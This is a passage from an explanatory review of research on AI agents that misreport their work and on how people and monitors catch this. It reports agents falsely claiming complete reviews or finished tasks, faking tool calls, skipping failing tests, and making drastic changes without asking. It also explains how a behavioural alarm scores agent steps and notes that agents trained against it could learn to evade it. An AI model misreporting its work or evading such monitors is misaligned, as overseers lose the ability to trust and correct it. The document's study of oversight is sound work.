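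Kumar and colleagues also ran a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same desktop tasks, and it admitted failure 142 times. They concluded that greater capability had made the stronger agent unwilling to report trouble. Two agents are too few to show this, and the counts suggest another explanation. The weaker agent claimed completion in 214 runs and reached the step limit in 147, which apparently accounts for all 361 of its runs. Its admissions therefore seem to have come only when it had no steps left.

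Other agents also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files such as the code of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs:

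| What the agent reported | Runs with unread files |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 |
| Admitted the gap | 152 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. The researchers made the reviews long because shorter ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to everyday tasks.

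### An alarm that ignores the final report

Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that judges an agent by its behaviour while it works. At each step, the alarm combines six measurements into a score. They include how much text the agent produces, how often its reasoning mentions that something isn't working, how unusual the step looks beside steps from successful runs, and whether the agent keeps returning to the same screens. A higher score means more signs of trouble. The alarm keeps a running total:

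new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, about 17 in the main test. A run that scores 1.5 at every step adds one point each time and sets off the alarm at step 17. If several normal steps follow an odd one, the total falls back towards zero.

The researchers chose the threshold to limit false alarms. They tested it on successful runs that they had not used to build the alarm, starting very high and lowering it for as long as a statistical test showed that the false-alarm rate was below 10%. This gives 95% confidence that the alarm will sound in at most 10% of successful runs. The guarantee holds only while successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When a stronger model took over the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled. The method also does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will detect.

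The alarm sounded in 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones. When it detected a failure, it did so a median of 31 steps before the end, which would give a supervisor time to step in. But the failed runs it detected were mostly long, and half of all failed runs lasted 23 steps or fewer. Much of the alarm's success also comes from run length alone. An alarm that only counted steps detected 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate, compared with 42% for the full version.

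The alarm worked best when the agent struggled for a long time. It detected 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of five in the document editor and media player. The failures it missed were typically short and orderly and ended with a confident claim. A person watching the screen might well have missed them too. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style, so its behaviour gave no sign of trouble.

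No human supervisors took part. In a further test on 70 of the failed tasks, the alarm called in a stronger AI model, which could correct the agent or order a new plan. It did so in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks then succeeded. Some may have succeeded only because a second attempt can turn out differently. It is unknown whether people would respond to such an alarm or start to ignore it after enough false ones.

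### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied agent failures as users described them on Reddit. They counted as a failure any case in which an agent departed from how the user expected it to do the work, even if the result was fine. They collected 163,487 posts from eight communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts from each community until they had found 15 that described a failure, and sorted these 120 posts into categories. They then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, checked its suggestions by hand, and added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups.

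A classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts:

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Makes a drastic change without asking |
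| Social norms | 6.8% | Answers criticism with flattery |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals another customer's details |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips failing tests to make the rest pass |

More than half of the misrepresentations concerned the agent's own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it was supposed to change, despite reporting that it had.

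The 17.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are false. People are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating failures, and they don't complain about false reports they still believe.

### Whether people would notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, almost half of them software engineers. Each person considered five of the 23 kinds of failure. For each one, they read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words, said whether they had experienced it, and rated how easy it was to notice from 1 to 5. People who had not experienced a failure but could imagine it happening rated it about half a point less noticeable than people who had experienced it.

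This could mean that people without experience of a failure are overlooking it, but the survey can't show that, because no respondent had to find a failure. The groups also answered different questions, since people with experience rated a real failure they remembered and everyone else predicted how easily they would notice one.

People can also tell the survey only about failures they noticed. Suppose an agent falsely tells 100 people that it succeeded, and 30 of them find out. Those 30 will say they have experienced this failure, and many may remember it as easy to notice. The other 70 will sincerely say it has never happened to them, as they would if it never had, so the survey can't show how many failures go unnoticed.

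To find false reports that nobody has complained about, researchers have to check a sample of all reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared each of 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of the agent's earlier work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The researchers did not count how many of the 162 reports misled the developers, which would require asking them what they believed at the time.

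### Inside or outside the gulf of evaluation

The literal definition of the gulf of evaluation includes false reports, because they leave a person with a wrong idea of the system's state. Norman had already used a similar example, a refrigerator with misleading labels.

But false reports don't fit the stages of evaluation. Suppose the traveller's agent reports that it has booked her flight when the payment has failed. She perceives the message, interprets it and judges that a booked flight meets her goal. She makes no mistake at any stage but still has no ticket. If this counted as a failure to perceive the missing ticket, every false belief would count as a failure of perceiving, and knowing the stage would no longer help a designer decide what to change.

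The refrigerator's labels were also easier to fix, because the manufacturer could have printed accurate ones. An agent's developer can't write an accurate report in advance, because nobody knows whether the agent will succeed. A person or other software has to check each time.

It is therefore better to treat false reports as a separate cause of failed oversight. The gulf of evaluation still matters when the trace shows what happened but the user reads only the summary. In the run where the agent wrote that it was going in circles, a display that highlighted this remark might have prompted someone to check the result.

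The distinction affects what a designer should do. If the agent's message reads "itinerary held, ticketing pending", the traveller may not realise that she has no ticket yet, and plainer wording would help. If the message reads "booked" but the payment failed, plainer wording can't help, just as tidy annotations could not help reviewers when the annotations repeated the agent's errors. The traveller needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the airline's own confirmation. For a coding agent, that evidence could be the changed files. One person surveyed by Mittal and colleagues habitually reviewed the changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

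An agent can report success based on real evidence about the wrong thing. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the older version. In another, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place. The user found out because the project's page still showed the original conflicts.

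The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The behavioural alarm has a related weakness because it relies partly on what the agent writes in its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues advise developers never to train an agent against the alarm, because the agent could learn to avoid the phrases that trigger it.

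Independent records bring back the ordinary gulf of evaluation, because a raw log is usually harder to read than a summary. Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's recorded actions. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The model used in the detector found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

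It is less clear how much people benefit from independent evidence. The HANSEL trial with live web pages can't settle this, because participants could see the full record of the agent's steps with either display. A direct test would give one group the agent's report and another group an equally long independent record that is no easier to read, then count how many false completion claims each group catches.
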